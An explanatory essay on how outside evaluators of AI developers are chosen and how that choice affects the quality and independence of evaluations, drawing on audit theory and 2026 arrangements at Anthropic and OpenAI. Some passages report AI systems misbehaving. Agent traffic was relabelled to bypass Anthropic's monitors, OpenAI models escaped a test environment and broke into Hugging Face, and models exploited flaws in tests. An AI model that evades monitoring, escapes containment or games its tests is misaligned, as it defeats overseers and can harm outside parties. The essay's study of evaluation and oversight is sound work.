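# Who Chooses the Outside Evaluators of AI Systems, and How the Choice Affects Evaluation Quality

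## What an outside AI evaluation is and who makes the decisions in it

An outside AI evaluation is an examination of an AI system, or of the company that builds it (the developer), by an organisation that the developer does not own or run (the external evaluator). The external evaluator may be a non-profit research group, a consulting firm or a government institute. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all opened some of their work to outsiders. Developers also test their own models, and they start with better access and more background knowledge than outsiders. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, accepted that internal testing was the more mature practice at the time, but thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough because companies may go easier on themselves than outsiders would.

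In 2026, the developer of an AI system usually chooses its outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported experts' concern that this weakens the evaluators' independence. Choosing includes at least seven separate decisions, and whether evaluations would be better if someone else chose depends on what those decisions are and on what "better" means.

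### What evaluators examine

Much of the early work tested what a model can do, especially whether it can do something dangerous, such as help a novice towards a biological weapon. The evaluator sends tasks to the model through an interface that the developer provides, and scores the results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that most third-party evaluation has taken this form, which reveals little about what goes on inside the company.

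Evaluators also attack safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors and restrictions that a developer puts around a model. In March 2026 a researcher from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit) spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to evade the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. One flaw was that the monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and let it bypass them. A tester with access only to the finished model could not have seen this flaw.

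An outside evaluation can also cover company practices, such as how staff respond to an alarm, who signs off a release, and how securely the company stores its models. Evaluators draw on documents and interviews for this as much as on tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking at the whole organisation, since a model can do harm even if the developer never releases it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) instead favours shifting attention towards how a model is used. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check.

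People use the terms in this field loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" only for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses a model, a system or the organisation behind it. An audit is narrower than an evaluation and checks a developer's claims or practices against stated criteria, so that other people can rely on the result.

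Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, makes a distinction that matters more for the choice of evaluator. Some evaluators generate facts, for instance by running a dangerous-capability test. Others analyse existing evidence, most of it from the developer, and judge whether it supports the developer's conclusion. Shlegeris suspects that the two jobs need very different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. If he is right, any ranking of evaluators has to specify which job it is for.

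Outside evaluations also vary in purpose. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are developers, lists three uses for third-party assessment: to confirm the developer's claims, to add independence of method, and to supply expertise that the developer lacks. A company that needs a virologist for a month has good reason to find one itself, but an outsider who wants confirmation that the company is telling the truth should reasonably care who chose the evaluator.

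Outside evaluation of this kind is only a few years old. Before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI invited a team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, to try early versions of the model, and Anthropic did the same with Claude. METR has since insisted that these were informal pilots and should not be called audits, because the team could not fine-tune GPT-4, did not have the final version, and worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave it no right to share its findings with outsiders. Government institutes in Britain and the United States later tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, using an unredacted copy, a draft internal critique and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier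 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave access to their most capable internal models. That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate on site for six days. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes the first result of that promise, which Anthropic announced on 15 October: six METR employees had desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff. People in this position are usually called embedded evaluators.

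### Seven decisions inside one choice

METR is an organisation, but one person, the evaluation lead, directs each evaluation and answers for its conclusions. In the three-week exercise at Anthropic, the lead was the researcher David Rein, the only member of the team, and Shlegeris lists the work under his name without mentioning METR. Somebody else from METR might have tried different attacks or stopped sooner. Choosing the organisation therefore leaves open who will lead the evaluation and how they will do it. The developer may also have a say in who does the work, since Charnock and colleagues include the vetting of individual evaluators among the security terms a developer could set.

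Kalkar and colleagues say that developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Different parties can hold these powers, so the table lists each one separately, with an example of how it works in practice.

| Decision | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Which organisations are fit to do the work | Anthropic applies four conditions of its own; a California agency will designate "independent verification organisations", private evaluators with official approval (Kalkar and colleagues) |
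| Who selects | Which evaluator examines which developer | Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers (Reuters) |
| Who pays | Where fees, salaries and computing power come from | METR lives on donations, but developers have given it model access and usage credits (METR) |
| Who approves the team | Which individuals do the work, and who leads | METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work (Clubic) |
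| Who sets scope and access | Which questions the evaluator may pursue, and with what material | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR at Anthropic (Reuters) |
| Who controls publication | What readers outside the developer learn | Some of Anthropic's evaluators need its approval to publish; METR does not (Reuters) |
| Who can end the engagement | When work stops, and whether it resumes | OpenAI agreed to extend a planned two-day visit to six days (Charnock and colleagues) |

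A reform can transfer one of these decisions to someone else without changing who makes the others. An Illinois law passed in July 2026 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must be competent and financially independent, but the law names no authority to judge who meets those requirements, and the developer still chooses whom to hire. In its arrangement with METR, Anthropic gave up its veto over publication but kept the power to choose the evaluator.

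Giving evaluators a decision helps little if they lack the means to act on it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) separates authority over design (who decides what to test and how) from authority over infrastructure (who controls the computing power, data, funding and model access that the tests need). It coded twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 on both. Evaluators who designed the work but did not control the infrastructure never reached more than partial independence. The sample is small, and the coding measured whether evaluators could choose their tests, publish and continue their work, not whether their findings were right. Evaluators in much richer places have also lacked the means they needed. When METR and Redwood went into OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, they could not query the model involved, and there was so much material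 that they had to leave substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

### What makes an evaluation good

The standard definition comes from accounting. Linda DeAngelo, in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981), defined the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market judges it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounts and report it. In symbols:

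Q = P(detect) × P(report given detection)

An auditor's chance of detecting a breach depends on skill, effort and what the auditor gets to see. DeAngelo used the chance that an auditor would report a breach after finding it as the measure of the auditor's independence from the client. Quality is the product of these two probabilities, so an evaluation has none if the evaluator is certain to miss problems or to stay silent about them.

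A less skilled evaluator can score higher if it reports more of what it finds, as an example with invented numbers shows. Evaluator A detects 80% of real problems and reports half of those, so Q = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40. Evaluator B detects only 50% but reports 90% of what it finds, so Q = 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.45, slightly better than A. Suppose the developer then gives B weaker access, and B's detection rate falls to 40%. Its score drops to 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, below A's. B scores higher than A only while its detection rate stays above about 44% (0.40 ÷ 0.90), which is less than six percentage points below its original rate.

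With the same numbers, a clean report may be only weak evidence that a model has no serious problem. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the model has one, and that neither evaluator raises false alarms. If A reports nothing, that chance falls only to about 20%. If B has full access and reports nothing, it falls to about 19%. The remaining chance is 0.3(1 − Q) ÷ [0.3(1 − Q) + 0.7], which is near zero only if Q is much higher.

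Most of the seven decisions mainly affect one factor in DeAngelo's product. The evaluator's qualifications, the team, the scope and the access affect what the evaluator can find. Payment, control of publication and the power to end the engagement affect what it is willing or able to disclose. Selection affects both. A developer knows the technical field well and may pick the most skilled evaluator available, or it may pick the most accommodating one. Determining which tendency is stronger requires evidence beyond the formula.

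The definition has gaps when applied to AI. It leaves out false alarms, counts a trivial flaw the same as a grave one, and doesn't specify who should receive the findings. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that reviews part of Anthropic's risk reporting, could tell Anthropic everything it finds and would still need the company's approval to publish, so the quality of its work might be high for Anthropic's managers and much lower for everyone else. Nobody can directly observe either probability outside a test with planted faults, because outsiders can't distinguish a problem the evaluator missed from one it found and left out.

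### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors use "independence" in two senses. Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor reaches a judgement without being influenced by the client's interests or the auditor's own. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed outsider, looking at the auditor's ties to the client, would find no cause to doubt the auditor's objectivity.

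An evaluator can be independent in fact without appearing so, and the reverse. One that takes a developer's money may still report every fault it finds, while one that takes none may soften its wording because it hopes to be given access again next year. Shlegeris says that Redwood is mostly free of the pressure to keep access, since it depends little on official relationships with developers and could survive losing them. An evaluator whose whole programme needs inside access has more to lose. DeAngelo's reporting probability depends on independence in fact, but no one can observe that directly, so rules tend to address appearance. Charnock and colleagues point out that US audit firms must describe in writing every relationship that "may reasonably be thought to bear on" their independence, before they accept a client and every year afterwards.

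Financial ties are the easiest to list on such a form. Kalkar and colleagues describe a connection that is harder to list. Evaluators and developers' staff come from a small pool of people, often know each other socially, and tend to share a view of which AI risks matter. Rules about fees don't address this connection. Excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would, but Charnock and colleagues think a blanket exclusion is impractical and undesirable because so few people have the expertise.

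### The AEF-1 standard

The nearest thing AI evaluation has to a common rule on these points is AEF-1, which Stosz and colleagues wrote in 2025 for the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Staff from METR (2025) contributed to it. The standard sets minimum conditions for a particular evaluation to count as independent. Adan and colleagues summarise the main ones:

- **Access.** The evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can study its internal workings.
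- **Resources.** There is enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do the job thoroughly.
- **Analytic autonomy.** The evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- **Transparency.** The evaluator is open about its methods.

Access and resources help an evaluator find problems, and freedom to decide how to present the results helps it report them. Transparency about its methods lets readers guess how much it could have missed.

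Charnock and colleagues report that the forum's 2026 conditions for embedded assessments require evaluators to disclose and manage relevant conflicts of interest, keep full editorial control, and avoid both significant commercial ties to the developer and any payment that depends on the outcome. Shares in the developer are the most obvious such tie, since bad findings could lower their value. An organisation can refuse to hold any, which Clubic reports is part of what Anthropic means by independence. Individual staff may also own shares, perhaps from an earlier job, and the usual remedy is recusal, meaning that the person takes no part in evaluating that company. Recusal is harder to arrange in a small organisation than in a large one, because the person with the shares may also be the only one who understands the system.

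Anthropic has four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). These overlap heavily with AEF-1. Expertise includes the ability to notice when a test has failed, for example because the model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Neither list covers who should choose the evaluator. AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues observe, presupposes an evaluator that already has enough access for the question of compliance to arise, and a developer could satisfy all four of Anthropic's conditions with an evaluator it had picked itself.

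## The case for letting developers choose their evaluators

Companies that pick their own outside evaluators defend the practice mainly on practical grounds. Few outsiders have the skill to evaluate these systems, and a developer must protect trade secrets and hazardous information from the ones it lets in. New models come out only months apart, which leaves little time to appoint anyone. A developer can also give access now, whereas a law may take years to pass and more to take effect. This argument can hold even if developers aren't impartial, as long as anybody else would currently choose worse or too late.

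### Few evaluators, hard tests

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Far fewer suit any particular job. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), few people can both draw out a model's full abilities and understand the relevant science, and outside methods vary in quality, so developers need to select carefully. For example, a test of what a model knows about pathogens may measure ordinary microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. Someone trying to bypass a chemistry filter has to know alternative notations for a compound that the filter might miss. An evaluator without that background could run every test correctly and still wrongly suggest that a model is safe.

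Developers employ many of the people who could spot such an evaluator. Anthropic once told NTIA that talent for red-teaming (attacking a model to expose its flaws) "currently resides within private AI labs". NTIA was also worried about the supply of evaluators, but it favoured more federal support for independent auditors and a government able to run evaluations itself. If a shortage of evaluators justifies letting developers choose, that justification weakens as the supply grows.

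OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of how poor technique can badly distort results. A model that carries out long tasks works through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and retries. A weak harness or a small budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) makes the model look less capable than it is. When Britain's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

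These examples are good evidence that developers should brief evaluators, but weaker evidence that developers should choose them, because OpenAI could give the same guidance to an evaluator that a government had picked.

### Secrets and deadlines

Some tests need material that would be dangerous if it leaked. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes letting outside groups in biology and cybersecurity test models with and without safeguards. A detailed account of how a safeguard works could also help someone defeat it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants evaluators to prove that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any.

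Developers also worry about commercial secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would worsen the shortage of evaluators.

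A developer that would be harmed by a leak has a fair claim to turn away an evaluator with poor security. But this supports only a right to refuse evaluators, which is narrower than a right to choose them. Someone else could draw up the list of evaluators, and the developer could reject names for stated security reasons.

Letting developers choose their evaluators can save time when there is little of it before a release. NPR found that SecureBio and OpenAI had agreed on five business days for SecureBio to test a model called Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. According to the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. An authority that took two weeks to appoint an evaluator would use up all of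 that time before testing began. A developer can instead choose an evaluator that already has a signed confidentiality agreement and working accounts and can start on the first day.

But developers set these deadlines themselves. When OpenAI wanted outside advice on gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download and modify, the review ran for several weeks. Embedding evaluators inside a company removes much of the remaining difficulty, because they don't need a new appointment before each release, whoever appoints them.

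The speed argument for voluntary access is strongest when the alternative is legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that laws take time while AI advances very quickly, so companies should act voluntarily in parallel. METR's team was inside Anthropic 33 days after the pledge, while the audits that Illinois voted for in July 2026 don't begin until 2028.

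Voluntary access covers only developers that agree to it, and the developer with the worst practices has the most to lose by agreeing. A commentary in Fortune (2026) credited OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing their recent incidents but objected that a safety system can't rest on voluntary transparency. A willing developer can also deliver less than it promised. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei by saying OpenAI would also take evaluators with employee-like access. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce this pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that their access fell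 short of what Altman had pledged.

### What the Forum and OpenAI advise

The Forum's report describes what its member companies do or are considering, but it sets no rules. OpenAI's two statements describe its own practice, and the 2026 statement also recommends standards for evaluation reports.

| Source | Selecting evaluators | Paying them | Briefing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, August 2025 | Select carefully, for expertise, rigour, independent judgement and security | No recommendation; sustainable funding is still an open problem | Share relevant documents and test results, but only the minimum necessary |
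| OpenAI, November 2025 | Match the kind of evaluator to the question; no selection procedure | Offer payment to all of them, never dependent on results | Confidentiality agreement; deeper access where the test requires it |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Not covered | Not covered | Guidance on drawing out full ability; a baseline test in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool; records of the model's reasoning where needed |

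Both organisations assume, without arguing for it, that the developer should select the evaluator. Under the Frontier Model Forum's approach, developers bring in evaluators "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". A model far from any dangerous threshold may need only a targeted check of the developer's own work, while one close to a threshold may also justify tests by outsiders using their own methods. The developer therefore controls how much evaluation takes place as well as who does it. The Forum would even accept the company's own staff for open-ended tests, if they have the expertise and are independent enough of the teams they examine.

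OpenAI uses outsiders to run their own tests, to review its methods, and to try the model on problems from their own fields. In biology, for example, a panel of experts worked through scenarios they had devised and scored how much the model would help a novice. The gpt-oss review was a check of methods. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the models to be dangerous in biology or hacking. Few organisations outside the big developers have the equipment for that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to criticise the procedure and the results. It adopted some of their recommendations for changing the procedure and published its reasons for rejecting others. Readers can check published reasons like these even when the developer has picked the reviewers.

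OpenAI argues that evaluators need stable funding, and it offers all of them money or free use of its models, though some decline. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that money is, as always, the difficulty and that evaluators need a viable business model. An evaluator that turns down developers' fees has to find donors or public grants. Banning such fees before another source of money exists would shrink a field that is already small. That is a reason to tolerate the fees for now, even if evidence from other industries shows that they bias findings.

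### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

The largest test of developer choice so far began six days after Amodei's pledge. He had promised that embedded evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intends) during and after training. He gave METR as an example of a suitable evaluator and cited a precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The precedent supports putting evaluators inside the company but counts against letting the company choose them, because bank supervisors work for a regulator. Clubic reported that Anthropic accepts that the parallel is imperfect.

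On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator under the pledge, with its specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Faculty was an independent British company with about 400 staff until Accenture agreed to buy it in January, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Accenture said Faculty had tested models for some of the world's leading AI developers. Faculty's team would attack Anthropic's models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. It would have access comparable to an employee's, so it could observe models during training, follow decisions about their release and talk to staff. Anthropic said many details were still unsettled.

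Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Neither sum is a fee for evaluations. Anthropic said the money would go towards building capacity for this kind of work, while Accenture described it as investment in AI safety, a much wider category.

Anthropic also pays Accenture. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". It had taken this position in June in its Advanced AI Framework, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. A pooled fund would collect money from many developers and pay evaluators through a separate administrator. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to try different funding arrangements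 with different evaluators. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported that it was already discussing a trial in which METR would use its own money.

The two companies were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced that they had formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model. Fudzilla's *Anthropic leans on Accenture to flog AI to cautious corporates* (2025) reported that the agreement was to run for three years and made Accenture one of Anthropic's three largest corporate customers. Accenture also sells a cybersecurity platform, Cyber.AI, that it launched with Anthropic. Anthropic is therefore paying Accenture to look for faults in a model that Accenture buys from Anthropic and helps other companies adopt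 for a fee. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to the press releases.

### The open letter's conditions

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The number of signatories later passed 200. The letter, as quoted by AFP, set three minimum conditions: frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

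**Ownership.** The agreement meets this condition. Accenture is a listed company with its own shareholders, Faculty belongs to Accenture, and Anthropic controls neither.

**Other commercial business.** The agreement fails here unless "significant" is read very generously. Accenture could reply that Anthropic matters little to a firm of its size. It has about 799,000 staff, so the 30,000 it planned to train on Claude are fewer than 4%. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture calls Anthropic a strategic partner and has a business group devoted to selling Claude. The managers of that group would feel the loss of Anthropic's goodwill even if it barely affected the company's accounts. Accenture could separate Faculty from the consultants who sell Claude, but the separation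 would be incomplete at the top because Marc Warner is both Faculty's chief executive and Accenture's chief technology officer.

**Contingent payment.** The agreement appears to meet this third condition, though this is less certain. Nothing the companies announced ties Accenture's fee to its conclusions, and the letter doesn't forbid an evaluator to take a fee from the company it examines. It does rule out any "other reward" that depends on the findings. Anthropic could give Accenture more consulting business after a gentle report, or less after a harsh one, without mentioning this in the evaluation contract. The existing partnership, which breaches the second condition, therefore also makes the third harder to verify.

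Anthropic's criteria for evaluators also rule out financial or operational dependence on the company, according to Clubic. Accenture as a whole hardly depends on Anthropic for income, but its Claude practice does, and couldn't operate without Anthropic's models. Whether Accenture meets the criteria therefore depends on whether they apply to the whole corporation or only to the parts that deal with Anthropic. Reuters reported that by mid-October Anthropic was describing every evaluator partnership except METR's as early-stage.

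Defenders of developer choice can fairly point out that other evaluators have ties too. AFP reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and that some people on one project had close personal relationships with such staff. Personal ties are hard to avoid in such a small field, and the letter doesn't rule them out. METR's disclosed ties breach none of the three conditions, so at least one experienced organisation seems able to meet them.

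### Several evaluators, and their reputations

Anthropic mainly responds to such doubts by arguing that no single evaluator should matter too much. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reported that the agreement is non-exclusive, that Accenture will do similar work for other developers, and that Anthropic expects frontier developers to use several evaluators at once. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a few organisations.

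Two evaluators are much more likely than one to catch a problem if they examine the same question and fail for unrelated reasons. Take the two invented evaluators from the discussion of DeAngelo's formula, who find and report a real problem with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − (0.60 × 0.55) = 0.67. But if they fail together, because the developer withholds the same records from both or picked both for their tact, the chance could be as low as 0.45, which is no better than using the second evaluator alone.

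Developers have so far tended to divide the work by subject. At OpenAI, Apollo Research is examining whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, while Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training. At Anthropic, SecureBio reviews the chapter of the risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Dividing the work this way covers more subjects, but if one evaluator misses a problem, another may not check for it. There could be some overlap at Anthropic, where METR and Faculty both deal with alignment.

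Concern for its reputation may also keep an evaluator honest. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that "evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report". DeAngelo's 1981 paper argues that an auditor with many clients has more to lose if one of them is found to have bought its silence. Non-exclusive contracts help because an evaluator with several developers as clients is freer to offend one.

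Reputation works only if missed or suppressed problems eventually come to light, and much of what embedded evaluators see is confidential. Accenture's incentives are also more complicated than those of a firm that only audits. A damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's sales of Claude services within weeks, while a flaw it passed over might never surface. Having more developers as clients would not solve this, because Accenture had signed a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The letter's second condition would be a problem with OpenAI too.

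Anthropic doesn't present the current arrangement as permanent. It prefers pooled or public funding, and its chief executive now wants legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) made embedded evaluators one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. Developer choice is easiest to defend as a temporary measure that gives evaluators access while governments decide on something better. But a temporary measure with a five-year investment plan may shape what replaces it. Many of the evaluators trained in that time will have learned the job at firms that developers selected and paid, and any later authority will have to recruit from among them.

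## The case for giving the choice to an independent board committee

A developer can keep the choice of evaluator inside the company but take it away from managers, the people who most want a clean report. Under this proposal, a committee of independent directors, who hold no management job at the company, would hire the outside evaluator, set its pay, receive its findings and decide whether to keep it. Managers would give the evaluator access to records and answer its questions.

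An executive with a launch date has reason to prefer an evaluator who works fast and finds little. Even one who sincerely believes a model is safe will tend to see a sceptical evaluator as slow or unreasonable, and will look for another next time. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face, and that executives had called for faster testing. An evaluator who depends on such executives for the next contract can guess which findings they would prefer.

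Directors have authority inside the company and are somewhat removed from the pressure to meet its launch dates. A board can order staff to hand over records and can overrule the chief executive, which no outside body can do unless a law allows it. Directors already have to keep the company's secrets, and they can act without waiting for a legislature. The proposal therefore keeps most of the practical advantages that developers claim for choosing evaluators themselves.

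Directors also have a legal duty to oversee the company, and courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, have given that duty some force. After contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people in 2015, a shareholder sued the company's directors. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, go ahead in 2019, largely because the shareholder alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for monitoring food safety. A director of an AI company could conclude that its board needs a regular way to monitor the safety of its models. But directors owe this duty to the company, which is why the shareholder sued on Blue Bell's behalf, and a dangerous model may hurt people who have no connection with the company that made it. Where an honest report would cost the company more than the harm to those people would, the duty gives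 directors only a weak reason to want the honest report.

Directors may also know less about AI than managers do, which could cancel the benefit. The hypothetical evaluator A from the discussion of DeAngelo's formula detects 80% of real problems and reports half of them, for a score of 0.40. If a committee's protection against dismissal raised A's reporting rate to 70%, its score would rise to 0.56. If the committee instead picked a less skilled evaluator that also reported 70% of what it found, that evaluator would have to detect at least 57% of real problems (0.40 ÷ 0.70) to match A's original score. A committee could therefore judge skill somewhat less well than the managers it replaces without losing the benefit, but not much less well.

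### The model in financial auditing

Managers of US listed companies used to have a large say in hiring the auditor and negotiating its fee, even where the board had an audit committee. Congress tried to end this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 301 makes the audit committee "directly responsible for the appointment, compensation, and oversight" of the outside auditor. The auditor reports directly to the committee, which also settles disagreements between the auditor and managers about the accounts.

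Other parts of the section support this power. Committee members may not take any fee from the company beyond their pay as directors or have any other affiliation with it. The committee can hire its own lawyers and advisers, and the company must provide whatever money the committee decides they and the auditor need. The committee must also set up a way for employees to anonymously raise concerns about the accounts. Stock exchanges enforce these rules by refusing to list companies that don't comply.

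Under section 301, the company still pays the auditor, and only the choice of auditor moves from one group inside the company to another. The section doesn't stop managers from recommending an auditor or meeting the candidates.

A committee also needs information that managers haven't filtered. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Jonas Schuett (2025) recommends a team of employees who check whether the company's risk management works, which is a common arrangement in other industries. The team is independent of senior managers and reports directly to the board, usually to the audit committee. Schuett uses a standard scheme called the Three Lines Model, in which operating staff manage the risks they create, risk and compliance specialists support and challenge them, and internal auditors separately assess for the board whether all of this is working.

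An internal audit team could help directors choose an evaluator by telling them which parts of the company most need an outside examination, and could later tell them whether the evaluator had looked in the right places. Without such a team, directors would depend on managers for both judgments. Schuett accepts that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it is only as good as its staff's ability to recognise bad practice.

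### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine, the company signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of controls and audits, whose wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026):

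1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports on it.

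The fourth clause commits each company to designate a committee "to oversee and receive reports from" the teams running the controls and the internal and external auditors. The committee must also ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. Section 301 likewise has audit committees oversee auditors, who report to them directly, but it also puts the committees in charge of appointing and compensating the auditors. None of the Accord's four clauses specifies who appoints the external auditor, sets its fee or may dismiss it, and none defines "independent" for either the auditor or the committee.

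In 2002, Congress listed the appointment, compensation and oversight of auditors separately, which suggests that it didn't think oversight covered the other two, though a generous reader could argue that overseeing an auditor includes the power to hire and fire it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord doesn't set up a common, government-appointed auditor. Each company is therefore free to let its committee choose the auditor or leave the choice to managers.

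The commitments are also voluntary. Trump called them "morally binding", but Duball found that nobody had announced a way to enforce them. By contrast, a listed company that ignores section 301 can lose its listing. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the committee pledge as part of a wider acceptance that boards are responsible for AI (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). It also warned that the signatories' promise to meet regularly and set common standards could raise antitrust concerns.

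The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. According to CNA (2026), the White House statement commits the companies to form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, added that the companies must announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of December, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

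Under these dates, the company would hire the auditor a month before the committee is first expected to meet. A company that already has a suitable committee could let it choose the auditor in December, but the statement does not call for this. If a company still has to form a committee, its managers will probably choose the first auditor, and the committee will inherit their choice.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

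OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. In a progress report for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) said the committee oversees major releases and can delay one until safety concerns are resolved. The committee's position became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured commitments about the committee in return for not opposing the change. OpenAI made its commitments to California in a signed *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

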